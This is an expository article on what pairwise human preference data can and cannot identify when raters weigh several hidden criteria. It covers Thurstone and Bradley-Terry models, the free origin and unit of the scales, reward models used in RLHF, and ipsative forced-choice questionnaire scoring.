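# What pairwise human preferences can identify when raters weigh several hidden criteria

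## Paired choices, hidden criteria and what identification means

In a paired comparison, a person looks at two things and picks one. Psychologists, food technologists and market researchers have collected such judgements for about a century, partly because people find it easier to compare two objects than to rank a long list, as Cattelan (2012) notes in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*. Developers of large language models now collect them too. A rater reads two answers to the same question and marks the better one, and the developer trains a model on these choices. The rater usually cares about several qualities at once, such as accuracy, warmth and safety, but the record holds only the winner. This raises the question of what can be inferred from the winners alone about the separate qualities and how much each rater cares about them. Statisticians treat this as a problem of identification,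 which is the study of what even unlimited data could settle.

Suppose someone asks how long cooked rice keeps in the refrigerator. Answer *a* gives the right number of days and nothing else. Answer *b* is friendly and adds a tip about airtight boxes, but its number is off by a day. The rater picks *b*. She may care more about warmth than a day's error, or she may care more about accuracy but have missed the error, or she may have picked *b* mainly because *a* was curt and struck her as rude. Her recorded choice is the same in all three cases. It shows only that *b* as a whole appealed to her more at that moment, and she might pick *a* tomorrow.

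### Thurstone's law and the Bradley-Terry model

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone based a theory of measurement on the fact that people's judgments are inconsistent. An observer who compares the same two handwriting specimens several times does not always prefer the same one. Thurstone concluded that the impression a specimen makes varies from one occasion to the next, and he defined the psychological scale so that the impressions of any one specimen are normally distributed on it. The observer picks whichever specimen makes the larger impression at the time. Later writers call this impression a utility.

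Let $S_a$ and $S_b$ be the average utilities of two options, $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_b$ their standard deviations, and $r$ the correlation between their fluctuations. The difference between two such utilities is again normal, so

$$P(a \text{ over } b) = \Phi\left(\frac{S_a - S_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 - 2r\sigma_a\sigma_b}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is the probit formula. Thurstone used it in reverse, to get distances on the scale from observed proportions. In the simplest version, Case V, the standard deviations are equal and the correlation is zero; if 84 per cent of judgements favour *a*, then *a* lies about 1.41 standard deviations above *b*.

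Thurstone's conditions for the law matter when raters weigh several criteria. The experimenter must first specify the attribute to be judged, such as greyness, weight or excellence of handwriting. A rater asked only "which answer is better?" has to choose the attribute herself. The law also originally applied to one observer who repeats each judgement many times. To use it on a group in which each person judges a pair once, Thurstone had to assume that impressions are normally distributed across people as well. He thought this safe unless the group was "split in some curious way" because some people favoured a certain feature and others disliked it. Raters who disagree about accuracy and warmth are such a group. An outsider cannot correct their choices either, because comparative judgements have no objective criterion of correctness, according to Thurstone's companion article *Three Psychophysical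 Laws*.

The Bradley-Terry model replaces the normal curve by the logistic one. Each option has a positive worth $\pi$, and

$$P(a \text{ over } b) = \frac{\pi_a}{\pi_a + \pi_b} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\lambda_a - \lambda_b)}}, \qquad \lambda = \log \pi.$$

Ernst Zermelo devised the Bradley-Terry model for chess players in the 1920s, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) collect many derivations of it in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, including one very close to Thurstone's. This derivation assumes that an impression arises from many small stimuli. If the mind averages them, the impression is normally distributed and Thurstone's formula follows. If the strongest stimulus determines the impression, it follows an extreme-value distribution, most often the Gumbel, and the Bradley-Terry formula follows. The choice between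 the two models matters little in practice because they usually fit almost equally well. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, likened it to the choice between logits and probits in biological assay.

Cattelan writes both models as $F(\mu_a - \mu_b)$, with $F$ normal or logistic, and fits the normal version to the choices of 303 Vienna students among six universities for a semester abroad. The estimated worth is 0.982 for London and 0.561 for Paris. Stockholm's worth is set to zero by convention, because comparisons alone don't determine an origin. The model predicts a share of $\Phi(0.421)$, or 0.66, for London over Paris. Of the students, 186 chose London, 91 chose Paris and 26 had no preference. If the undecided are split evenly, London's observed share is also 0.66.

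### Weighted criteria and two kinds of label

A student who prefers London to Paris has presumably thought about language, rent and reputation, and a single worth adds all of that up. To write down what goes into the total, let the criteria be $k = 1, \dots, K$. The criterion utility $u_k(a)$ is how good response *a* is on criterion $k$, and the weight $w_{ik}$ is how much rater $i$'s overall judgement moves with that criterion. The overall utility is the weighted sum

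$$t_i(a) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ik}\, u_k(a).$$

At the moment of choice some noise joins each total, and the rater picks the larger result. Hence

$$P_i(a \text{ over } b) = F\left(\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ik}\,[u_k(a) - u_k(b)]\right).$$

Suppose $F$ is logistic, and the curt answer about rice scores 3 on accuracy and 0 on warmth, while the friendly answer scores 1 on accuracy and 2 on warmth. A rater with weight 2 on accuracy and 1 on warmth gives the curt answer a total of 6 and the friendly answer a total of 4, and picks the curt answer with probability 0.88. If the weights are swapped, the totals are 3 and 5, and the probability falls to 0.12.

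The formula makes strong assumptions. The criterion utilities have no rater index, so raters are assumed to agree on how accurate and how warm an answer is and to differ only in how much they care about each. If a rater misses an error, the formula can only treat the effect on their choice as noise. Because the formula adds the weighted utilities, it also implies that enough warmth can make up for any fault, which is false of a rater who rejects every unsafe answer. Experimenters can test whether a weighted sum is the right rule.

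If an experimenter could measure the criterion utilities directly, finding the weights would be routine. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Bradley Terry model* describes a version by A. Springall in which the log worth of an option is a weighted sum of known variables, so only the coefficients need to be estimated. When the criteria are hidden, both factors of every product $w_{ik}u_k(a)$ are unknown, which causes most of the difficulty.

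The meaning of a label also depends on what the experimenter asks for. A holistic label records which response the rater prefers overall, without giving a reason. A per-criterion label records which response the rater judges better on one named criterion, and someone who prefers the friendly answer about rice may still mark the curt one as more accurate. The distinction is old in food testing, where Bradley's tasters might report a preference or say which sample was sweeter, smoother or whiter.

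Holistic choices contain some information about the criteria behind them. Maydeu-Olivares and Böckenholt, in *Structural Equation Modeling of Paired-Comparison and Ranking Data*, had 294 Spanish students choose between seven compact cars in all 21 possible pairs. A model in which the students valued each car independently of the others fitted badly, while one with two hidden factors fitted well. However, the model did not show what the factors represented. For example, liking for the Citroën AX was more strongly associated with liking for the Peugeot 106 than with liking for the Seat Ibiza, but the estimated associations did not explain why.

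Holistic labels are also the raw material of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method for fitting language models to human preferences. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the usual procedure. The developer takes a pretrained language model, removes its output layer and puts in one that produces a single number $r$ for a prompt and a response. Training then adjusts the parameters so as to maximise the average of

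$$\log \sigma\big(r(\text{preferred}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

over all labelled pairs, with $\sigma$ the logistic function. This is the Bradley-Terry model with $r$ in the place of $\lambda$, except that $r$ is a function of the text and so gives scores to answers that no rater ever read. The result is a scalar reward model. In a further stage the developer trains the language model itself to produce answers with a high $r$, subject to a penalty for straying far from its earlier behaviour.

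Liu and colleagues illustrate the data with a pair from PRISM, a collection of human feedback on several language models. The question is who the president of South Africa is. One answer is just "Jacob Zuma". The other gives Cyril Ramaphosa, with a warning that political positions can change and advice to check the latest sources. The rater preferred the longer answer, which was more up to date, more informative and more cautious. Any of these qualities could have decided the choice, but the training objective does not represent them separately, because $r$ has no index for criterion or rater.

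### When a quantity is identifiable

In *The Identification Zoo*, Lewbel (2018) finds more than two dozen terms for identification in econometrics and traces them to one idea, that a parameter is identified if someone who knew the entire population from which the data come would also know the parameter. For holistic labels, knowing the population means knowing the exact probability of each choice for every rater and every pair of responses.

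In *Identification*, Dufour and Hsiao (2007) call two sets of parameter values observationally equivalent if they give every possible observation the same probability. A quantity computed from the parameters is identifiable if any two observationally equivalent sets give it the same value. In their simplest example, a normal variable has mean $\mu_1 - \mu_2$. The data determine this difference but not $\mu_1$ or $\mu_2$ individually, because infinitely many pairs $(\mu_1, \mu_2)$ produce the same difference. A model can therefore have some quantities that are identifiable and others that are not.

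The rater with weights 2 and 1 shows how this works for criteria. Here are two descriptions of her, each with accuracy first and warmth second:

| | Weights | $u(a)$ | $u(b)$ | $t(a) - t(b)$ | $P(a \text{ over } b)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description 1 | (2, 1) | (3, 0) | (1, 2) | 6 − 4 = 2 | 0.88 |
| Description 2 | (1, 2) | (6, 0) | (2, 1) | 6 − 4 = 2 | 0.88 |

Description 2 doubles the accuracy utility of every response and halves the weight on accuracy. It also halves the warmth utilities and doubles the weight on warmth, so all choice probabilities stay the same. Given the logistic form, the difference in overall utility between two responses is identifiable from the rater's choices, but which criterion has the larger weight is not. The two descriptions differ only in their units, but the claim "she weighs accuracy twice as heavily as warmth" depends on those units, which can't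 be determined from her choices.

A shortage of data is a different problem. The observed share of choices for *a* has a standard error of about 0.03 after 100 labels on this pair, and about 0.003 after 10,000. More labels make the share more precise but can't distinguish the two descriptions, because both predict 0.88. In *discussion on identifiability and bayesian inference* (2022), an email exchange among statisticians, one participant calls structural and practical identifiability probably the most important pair of definitions. Structural identifiability usually refers to what perfect data could determine, and practical identifiability to what the available data can determine.

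Tests of fit can often detect a wrong model, but they cannot resolve non-identifiability. Bradley describes a small tasting of roast pork from hogs on three diets, in which two judges each compared every pair of diets five times. One judge chose the first diet in one of its ten comparisons, the other in seven of ten. Fitting a single set of worths to both judges shows no real difference between the diets (chi-square 1.07 on 2 degrees of freedom), but the test for disagreement between the judges gives 8.50, also on 2 degrees of freedom, which is evidence against shared worths. Bradley also reports that when the Bradley-Terry model failed on food and consumer data, one of the products often turned out to have a characteristic that the others lacked, so a bad fit may indicate an extra criterion. But no test of fit can choose between observationally equivalent descriptions, because they fit equally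 well by definition.

An estimator can fail to converge even when the parameter is identifiable. If a tennis player wins every match in the data, the standard Bradley-Terry estimate of that player's worth is infinite, as Cattelan points out, although the worth is identifiable and one defeat may be enough to make the estimate finite. The opposite case is more misleading, because a fitting routine may converge even though the model is not identifiable. The starting values or a penalty term then determine which of the equivalent descriptions it returns. Bayesian methods do not remove the problem. Dufour and Hsiao observe that a proper prior distribution always yields a proper posterior, but that the data can change beliefs about a parameter only if it is identifiable in the ordinary sense.

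### Questionnaires and response rating

Psychologists have worked with nearly the same equations for a long time, in order to measure people. A forced-choice questionnaire presents statements such as "I manage to relax easily" and "I am careful over detail" and asks which describes the respondent better. Item response theory, or IRT, is the family of models that predicts such answers from properties of the person and properties of the item. In the multidimensional version that Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) review in *Item Response Theory*, the probability of a positive answer to item $j$ is a logistic function of

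$$d_j + a_{j1}\theta_1 + \dots + a_{jK}\theta_K.$$

Each $\theta_k$ is a trait, meaning the person's standing on a measured characteristic, and each $a_{jk}$ is a loading, meaning how strongly the item's appeal depends on that trait. *Item Response Modeling of Forced-Choice Questionnaires* (Brown and Maydeu-Olivares, 2011) uses such a sum for the utilities in Thurstone's law. A statement's utility for a person is its average appeal, plus the sum of each trait times its loading, plus an error. The person picks the statement with the larger utility.

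The two settings then match term by term:

| Forced-choice questionnaire | Rating of responses |
|---|---|
| respondent | rater $i$ |
| statement | response $a$ |
| respondent's trait | weight $w_{ik}$ |
| statement's loading on the trait | criterion utility $u_k(a)$ |
| statement's utility for the respondent | overall utility $t_i(a)$ |

A trait corresponds to a weight. A conscientious person is drawn to "I am careful over detail" in the same way that a rater who gives accuracy a heavy weight is drawn to accurate answers. In both cases, the strength of the attraction is a property of the person multiplied by a property of the text. The average appeal of a statement can be treated as one more criterion, to which everybody gives the weight 1.

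Researchers usually use Thurstonian models to place stimuli on a scale. *Item Response Modeling of Paired Comparison and Ranking Data* (Maydeu-Olivares and Brown, 2010) shows how to use them to score the respondents instead. A scalar reward model belongs to the older tradition, since it scores the responses being compared and not the raters.

The match also fails in a way that matters for identification. Psychologists usually write each questionnaire statement for one known trait, and Brown and Maydeu-Olivares assume that every item measures only one trait. In a table of loadings, with a row for each statement and a column for each trait, all entries but one in each row are then zero, and the psychologist knows in advance where the zeros are. Chen and colleagues explain that, with a suitable pattern of zeros, replacing the traits with mixtures of them would put a nonzero loading where the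 design requires a zero. Answers to questions about rice have no such design. Each answer has some degree of accuracy, warmth, safety and whatever else raters notice, so every cell in the corresponding table of criterion utilities holds an unknown number.

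## The origin, the unit and the correlations that comparisons leave open

Some limits of holistic labels have nothing to do with hidden criteria. Even if a developer wants only a rater's overall utility $t_i(a)$ for every response, and not how she arrives at it, unlimited comparisons determine it only in part. Tsai (2001), in *Analysis of Paired Comparison Data Using Monte Carlo EM Algorithms*, attributes this to two properties of the data. A choice depends only on the difference between two utilities, so the zero point of the scale is free. A choice is also discrete and records the sign of that difference but not its size, so the unit is free too.

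### A free origin for every prompt

Adding 10 to the utility of every response leaves the difference $t_i(a) - t_i(b)$ unchanged, and so every choice probability stays the same. The choices therefore can't show whether the winning answer is excellent or only the better of two poor ones. Böckenholt (2004), in *Comparative judgments as an alternative to ratings*, says all comparative methods share this problem, because a person can judge one item more positively than another without finding either attractive.

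The problem is worse for language models because raters normally compare answers to the same prompt. Let $r(x, y)$ be the utility of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Adding a number $b(x)$ that depends only on the prompt changes no choice probability. Suppose the two answers about rice have utilities 6 and 4, and two answers about the president of South Africa have utilities 3 and 1. The worse rice answer then seems better than the better political one. Adding 5 to both political utilities reverses this order without changing the probability of any label.

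The comparisons can be drawn as a graph, with a dot for each response and a line between any two responses that raters compare. If a chain of lines connects two responses, the utility differences along the chain add up to the difference between those two. If the graph has separate pieces, the origin of each piece can be set independently. Ten thousand prompts with two answers each, compared only with each other, make ten thousand pieces. Comparisons between answers to different prompts would join the pieces, but the joined graph would still have one free origin.

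Fixing that last origin takes extra information. *Using Calibration Questions to Obtain Absolute Scaling in MaxDiff* (Orme, 2009) gets it from calibration questions in MaxDiff, a survey method that scales items by preference or importance.

A reward model's training objective contains only score differences within a prompt. Scores look comparable across prompts because one network computes them all, but how they line up depends on the network's architecture, its starting values and any penalty on its parameters. Picking the best of several answers to one prompt doesn't require an origin, and adding $b(x)$ doesn't change which policy is best, because it shifts every policy's average reward by the same amount. The origin does matter if a developer withholds every answer that scores below a fixed number, or averages scores by topic to find where the model does badly.

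### Strength of preference and noise

To see what happens to the unit, let the noise in rater $i$'s judgements have size $s_i$, so that

$$P_i(a \text{ over } b) = F\left(\frac{t_i(a) - t_i(b)}{s_i}\right).$$

Doubling all of a rater's utilities and her noise leaves her choice probabilities unchanged. With a logistic $F$, a difference of 2 with noise of size 1 gives a probability of 0.88, and so does a difference of 4 with noise of size 2. Choices therefore can't distinguish a rater who cares twice as much as her colleague from one who cares as much as the colleague but is half as noisy. The Bradley-Terry model obscures this ambiguity because it fixes the noise at the same size everywhere, which makes the noise the unit of measurement. When raters split 60 to 40 on a pair, the estimated difference is about 0.41, which could be a mild preference among careful raters or a strong preference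 among careless ones.

Econometricians who study choices between products or travel routes distinguish differences in scale, meaning in the amount of noise, from differences in taste, meaning in what people want. Their models have a weighted sum inside $F$ too, but the criteria are things like minutes and dollars, which the researcher can measure. The estimated coefficient on each criterion is the person's weight divided by the noise. Take three groups of travellers with invented coefficients:

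| Group | Per minute | Per dollar | Implied value of an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.10 | −0.50 | $12 |
| B | −0.05 | −0.25 | $12 |
| C | −0.05 | −0.50 | $6 |

Group B's coefficients are half of group A's throughout. Its members may care half as much about everything, or they may choose twice as noisily, and their choices of route can't show which. Group C differs from A in taste, because no common factor turns one set of coefficients into the other. The first column doesn't show that group C cares less about time, though. Its members may care as much about time as group A, care twice as much about money, and choose with twice the noise. The choices determine the ratio of the two coefficients, which is why economists like to report results as a value of time, but not which of the two weights differs between the groups. The ratio is meaningful only because minutes and dollars have known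 units. When the criteria are hidden, the choices don't determine even the ratio, as the two descriptions of the rice rater showed.

Some researchers look for evidence of preference strength outside the choice itself. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a person who chooses apples over oranges and bananas over grapes, which doesn't show which preference is stronger. Strength matters when an AI system has to choose between a safe, mediocre action and a risky one that is usually good. Fast answers often indicate strong preferences, but some annotators are faster than others and some texts take longer to read. The method therefore compares response times only within a homogeneous group, such as the labels of one annotator. It sorts the comparisons in each group from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to produce larger utility differences for the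 faster ones.

In tests on artificial data, Kaufmann and colleagues' method needed 61 to 83 per cent as many comparisons as the Bradley-Terry model to reach the same performance. The advantage disappeared when they shuffled the response times, so it came from the times. However, they had simulated those times from models in which stronger preferences produce faster answers, so the result shows that the method can use such a signal, but not how good the signal is in real annotators. Even a perfect ranking of differences by strength would fix the utilities only up to a linear transformation, which leaves the origin and the unit undetermined. Because the method compares each annotator only with herself, it cannot show that one annotator cares more than another.

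### Takane's errors and the n + 2 constraints

When many raters judge the same responses, a developer may also want to know whether raters who like one response tend to like another. Market researchers ask this to find out which products can replace each other. The correlation between $t_i(a)$ and $t_i(b)$ across raters measures this tendency.

Thurstone's model seems able to answer it. Let each of $n$ options have a utility that varies normally across raters, with means $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and let every rater judge every pair. The model is called unrestricted if $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ can take any values. In its original form it has a defect, which Maydeu-Olivares describes in *Thurstonian covariance and correlation structures for multiple judgment paired comparison data*. If each rater has one fixed utility per option and always picks the larger, her choices can never go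 in a circle. Three options allow eight patterns of choices, and the model gives probability zero to the two circular ones, such as *a* over *b*, *b* over *c* and *c* over *a*. Real people do sometimes choose in circles. In 1987 Yoshio Takane proposed adding a separate error to each comparison, so that the rater picks *a* if

$$t_i(a) - t_i(b) + e_i(a,b) > 0.$$

The errors are normal and independent of each other and of the utilities. With them, every pattern has some positive probability.

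Many versions of this model are still observationally equivalent. *Remarks on the Identifiability of Thurstonian Paired Comparison Models Under Multiple Judgment* (Tsai, 2003) shows which ones. *Identification and Small Sample Estimation of Thurstone's Unrestricted Model for Paired Comparisons* (Maydeu-Olivares and Hernández, 2007) uses this result to conclude that a researcher has to impose $n + 2$ constraints before the model has a unique solution.

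The number makes sense if one thinks of every rater as having an origin of her own. Let $g_i$ be rater $i$'s general fondness for all the options, and add it to each of her utilities. None of her differences changes. The average of $g_i$ across raters can be anything, so the means contain one free constant. But $g_i$ may also vary together with the utility of the first option, or the second, and so on up to the $n$th, which puts $n$ free numbers into the covariance matrix. The unit accounts for the last constraint. In symbols, if $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, $d$ any column of $n$ numbers, $c$ any positive number and $\Omega^2$ the matrix of error variances, then

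$$\tilde\Sigma = c\,\Sigma + d\mathbf{1}' + \mathbf{1}d', \qquad \tilde\Omega^2 = c\,\Omega^2$$

fits the data exactly as well as $\Sigma$ and $\Omega^2$ do, provided that the new matrices are still valid covariance matrices and the means change to match. Four options have four means and ten variances and covariances. Six constraints leave eight of these fourteen numbers for the data to determine.

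The missing personal origin is also a problem for psychologists who score people from forced choices, because it leads to ipsative scores, which show only how strong each of a person's traits is relative to their other traits.

### One set of choices, many correlations

Researchers can choose the constraints in different ways. Maydeu-Olivares and Hernández set the variance of every utility to 1, which turns $\Sigma$ into a correlation matrix $P$ and makes the results easier to read. They also set the last mean to zero and require the first option's correlations with the others to sum to 1. This last requirement is arbitrary. Without it, the same data fit equally well if

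$$\tilde P = cP + (1-c)\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}', \qquad \tilde\mu = \sqrt{c}\,\mu, \qquad \tilde\Omega^2 = c\,\Omega^2$$

for any positive $c$ that leaves $\tilde P$ a valid correlation matrix. Each correlation $\rho$ becomes $c\rho + 1 - c$.

Suppose three options have utilities that all correlate 0.2 with each other. Let the mean of *a* be 1 higher than the means of *b* and *c*, which are equal, and let each error have variance 0.4. The difference between two utilities then has variance $2(1 - 0.2) = 1.6$, and the error brings the total to 2. The share of raters who pick *a* over *b* is $\Phi(1/\sqrt{2})$, or 0.76. Two other values of $c$ give the same share:

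| $c$ | Correlation | Difference in means | Error variance | Total variance | Share for *a* over *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.76 |
| 1.25 | 0 | 1.12 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.71 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.76 |

All three versions also give the same share of raters for any combination of choices, because in each one the comparison of *a* with *b* correlates 0.4 with the comparison of *a* with *c*. Comparisons can't establish even whether the correlation among *a*, *b* and *c* themselves is positive, since it approaches 1 as $c$ gets smaller and falls to −0.5, the lowest value that three equally correlated variables can have, as $c$ rises to 1.875.

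Maydeu-Olivares and Hernández illustrate this with an experiment by K. Kroeger, in which 96 female students saw pairs of famous women and chose the one with whom they would rather spend an hour in conversation. Three of the women were former first ladies and three were athletes. Under the original constraints, the correlation between liking Nancy Reagan and liking Hillary Clinton was −0.37. The researchers expected people who like one to dislike the other, so they raised $c$ to 1.10, the largest value the data allowed, and the correlation became −0.51 with exactly the same fit. Their formula also allows $c = 0.6$, which makes the correlation +0.18.

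The transformation also changed which correlations were statistically significant. In the original solution, liking for Clinton had no significant correlation with liking for anyone else. In the transformed solution, it had a significant negative correlation with liking for the tennis player Jennifer Capriati. Significance can change in this way because the test compares a correlation with zero, and the choice of constraint sets the zero point.

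In a simulation in the same paper, Maydeu-Olivares and Hernández drew 1,000 artificial samples of 96 people from their fitted model and recovered the parameters with an average error of at most 0.02. But they analysed each sample under the constraint they had used to generate it. The simulation therefore shows that 96 people are enough to estimate the correlations once a constraint has been chosen, but it does not test whether that constraint is true.

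Some constraints can also exclude the true model. In the paper on covariance and correlation structures, Maydeu-Olivares sets all the utility variances and one error variance to 1. Maydeu-Olivares and Hernández show by counterexample that this does more than fix the unit. Their example has three options whose correlations are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 and whose error variance is 0.1. Raising the error variance to 1 requires $c = 10$, which changes the correlations to the impossible values −3, −5 and −6. A program that allows only valid correlations therefore could not reproduce the true model.

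### Case III, Case V and independence

Thurstone's simpler cases avoid these choices by assuming that utilities are uncorrelated. Case V also assumes equal variances, while Case III lets them differ. In *Remarks on the identifiability of thurstonian ranking models*, Tsai (2000) asked what such a model establishes when it fits. She grouped covariance matrices that predict the same rankings into equivalence classes and fully described the classes containing Case III and Case V. Both classes also contain matrices with correlated utilities. Her 2003 paper extends the approach to paired comparisons.

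An example from Maydeu-Olivares and Böckenholt shows how different two members of a class can look. They had 57 psychology students rank four career areas. Case V, which treats liking for clinical work as unrelated to liking for academic work, fitted the rankings well. They then applied Tsai's rule with arbitrarily chosen constants and got a matrix with variances between 1.6 and 3.2 and covariances between −0.4 and 1.1, which predicts exactly the same rankings. They conclude that the data are consistent with independent preferences but do not show that the preferences are independent.

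Comparisons can refute the assumption that utilities are uncorrelated, although they can't confirm it. If Case III fails, as it did for the compact cars, then no matrix in the equivalence class has uncorrelated utilities, so at least some of the utilities must be correlated. Comparisons can also distinguish Case III with unequal variances from Case V if there are at least three options, because Tsai's rule can turn the first kind of matrix into the second only when there are just two.

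All members of a class share the same relative distances between options. Maydeu-Olivares and Böckenholt define the squared distance between two options as the variance of the difference between their utilities. The numbers in $d$ cancel out of this variance, and $c$ scales every distance by the same factor. The data can therefore support a claim such as "opinions differ twice as much about *a* against *b* as about *a* against *c*", if this variance is the measure of how much opinions differ. Case V amounts to assuming that all the distances are equal.

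Cheng, Yang and Hsu (2025), in *Identifiability of Polychoric Models with Latent Elliptical Distributions*, take up Tsai's method and show that researchers can often do without Case V. To locate only the average differences between options, researchers can set the variance of the difference in each pair to 1, without assuming that the utilities are uncorrelated. Cheng and colleagues also recommend comparisons with more than two possible answers, such as "much better" and "slightly better", which let the researcher set the unit by placing the boundaries of the most extreme answers at −1 and 1. This works if "much better" means the same thing to everyone. If some raters use the phrase more freely than others, differences in strength of preference are again mixed up with differences in how people respond. Graded comparisons also supply no origin, because they still only compare options with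 each other.

### Reward models with a variance, and absolute anchors

Standard reward models give each answer one number, but some newer ones also estimate how much opinions about the answer vary. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study the version in which the utility of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is normal with mean $r(x,y)$ and standard deviation $s(x,y)$. The probability that raters prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

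$$\Phi\left(\frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{\sqrt{s(x,y_1)^2 + s(x,y_2)^2}}\right),$$

which is Thurstone's law with uncorrelated utilities. The attraction of such a model is that it might separate a small difference in quality from a large difference that people disagree about. A Bradley-Terry model can express disagreement only by moving the two scores closer together.

Fang and colleagues prove that preference data alone do not identify the mean and the standard deviation. Adding a constant to all means changes no probability, and neither does multiplying all means and standard deviations by the same positive number. Their proof uses one constant and one multiplier for the whole dataset. But since both answers in a comparison belong to the same prompt, the constant and the multiplier can differ between prompts without changing any probability. Standard deviations learned only from preferences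 therefore cannot show whether people disagree more about one prompt's answers than about another's, although a developer would probably want them for that purpose. They can still be useful within a prompt, because ranking answers by their mean minus a fixed multiple of their standard deviation gives the same order whatever the constant and the multiplier are.

The remedy in the paper is to ask two absolute questions about individual answers: is this answer better than a low threshold $\tau_1$, and is it better than a high threshold $\tau_2$? If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the probabilities of a yes, and $z_1$ and $z_2$ the corresponding points on the standard normal curve, then

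$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s\,z_1.$$

If the thresholds are 0 and 1, an answer that 84 per cent of people place above the low threshold and 50 per cent above the high one has a mean and standard deviation of about 1. An answer for which those shares are 60 and 40 per cent has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of almost 2, so it is somewhat worse on average and much more controversial. One threshold would fix only the origin, because it determines the ratio $(r - \tau_1)/s$ but not $r$ and $s$ separately, while the distance between two thresholds sets the unit.

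The preferences do not appear in these equations, so the absolute questions identify both quantities by themselves, and the comparisons only make the estimates more precise. This result depends on the thresholds staying fixed. If people expect more of an answer about medicine than of one about cooking, each topic again has its own origin.

The experiments provide weaker support than the proof. In a simulation with known means and variances, the model with two anchors recovered both, while models trained only on preferences did not. For the real datasets, however, Fang and colleagues had no absolute human judgements. They used scores from an existing reward model or from DeepSeek language models acting as judges, and set the thresholds at quantiles of those scores. "Good" therefore means scored highly by the judge relative to the rest of the dataset. The theorem assumes that the anchors and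 the preferences reflect the same utility, but a machine judge's scores may reflect a different one.

The anchored models were more accurate on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. After training on the MultiPref dataset, a Bradley-Terry model based on a small Llama model scored 71.7 per cent, a variance-aware model without anchors 73.2 per cent, and the anchored versions between 78.4 and 82.1 per cent. On another test, PPE-P, the version anchored with labels from DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 58.2 per cent, slightly below the Bradley-Terry model's 59.3. None of the unanchored models received the judges' labels in any form, so part of the gain on RewardBench may come from extra information about quality and not from solving the identification problem.

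Böckenholt's 2004 article presents three methods that may recover the missing origin and applies them to value judgements. All three compare nested models, meaning a model and a restricted version of it. Plain comparisons contain no information about the origin, so any such method has to add either another kind of data or an assumption. Böckenholt is mainly interested in how individuals differ, and an origin is more useful for that purpose than it is to Fang and colleagues, whose anchors describe each answer's overall distribution of utility but not which raters like which answers together.

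The example with three options shows what an origin for each rater would add. Suppose every rater also marks each option as acceptable or not, and that half of them accept *b* and half accept *c*. If the marks reflect their utilities without error, 28 per cent will accept both options when the correlation is 0.2, 25 per cent when it is 0, and 35 per cent when it is 0.6. The marks therefore distinguish three versions of the model that comparisons could not. But this works only if all raters use the same threshold for acceptance. If some lenient raters accept nearly everything, many will accept both options even when the utilities are uncorrelated, and leniency then has the same role in the absolute answers that general fondness, $g_i$, had in the comparisons.

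## Ipsative scores and the Thurstonian model of forced choice

Leniency is one reason psychologists turned to forced choice. When people rate the statements of a personality questionnaire one at a time, some agree with almost everything, some avoid the ends of the scale, and job applicants endorse whatever sounds good. A forced-choice questionnaire presents the statements in blocks, usually of two, three or four. The respondent ranks the statements in each block, or marks the ones most and least like her. In one block of the Customer Contact Styles Questionnaire, a test for sales and service staff, she has to choose among having imaginative ideas, getting over unfair criticism, needing to beat the opposition and being eager to help.

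A respondent choosing among four statements can't agree with all of them. If she tends to rate everything high, the habit raises all four utilities equally and doesn't change their order, just as a rater's general fondness for all options drops out of paired comparisons. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares (2012), in *How IRT Can Solve Problems of Ipsative Data in Forced-Choice Questionnaires*, cite a study of line managers who assessed behaviour at work. Forced choice raised the correlations between their assessments and related personal attributes by as much as 50 per cent. To discourage faking, test developers put equally desirable statements in the same block, so that an applicant who wants to make a good impression has no obvious answer.

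Forced choice can hide a respondent's overall level on the traits. Someone who is more imaginative, resilient, competitive and helpful than her colleagues may rank the four statements in the same order as someone who is below average on all four traits. The scoring and the statements determine how much a psychologist can recover about the overall level.

### Scores with a constant sum

Traditional scoring gives points for ranks. In a block of four, the statement marked "most like me" earns 2 points for its scale, the one marked "least like me" earns 0, and the other two earn 1 each. The points in a block therefore add up to 4 whatever the respondent chooses. The customer-contact questionnaire has 32 blocks and 16 scales, so everyone gets 128 points in total, and respondents differ only in how their points are spread over the scales. Such scores are called ipsative, a term the psychologist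 Raymond Cattell introduced in 1944, from the Latin *ipse*, "himself". L. E. Hicks showed in 1970 how they can mislead. A group of scientists may care as much about art as anyone else and still have a low average on a scale of aesthetic interest, only because their average on the scale of theoretical interest is so high.

The constant sum also settles some of the statistics in advance. Clemans (1966), in *An Analytical and Empirical Examination*, studied these properties, and the main ones take only a few lines to derive. Let $X_1, \dots, X_K$ be the scores on $K$ scales and $C$ their sum. Since $C$ is the same for everyone, it can't vary together with anything:

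$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathrm{Cov}(X_j, X_k) = \mathrm{Cov}(X_j, C) = 0.$$

Every row of the covariance matrix thus sums to zero. One entry in the row is the variance of $X_j$, so the other $K-1$ entries must add up to minus that variance. If all scales have the same variance $v$, the average covariance between two scales is $-v/(K-1)$, and the average correlation is

$$-\frac{1}{K-1}.$$

This average correlation is −0.5 for three scales, −0.07 for 16 and −0.03 for 30, regardless of how the traits are actually related. The argument also applies to any outside measure $Y$, because the covariances of the scales with $Y$ add up to $\mathrm{Cov}(C, Y)$, which is zero. With equal variances, the correlations with $Y$ also sum to zero, so if some scales of an ipsative test correlate positively with performance, others must correlate negatively.

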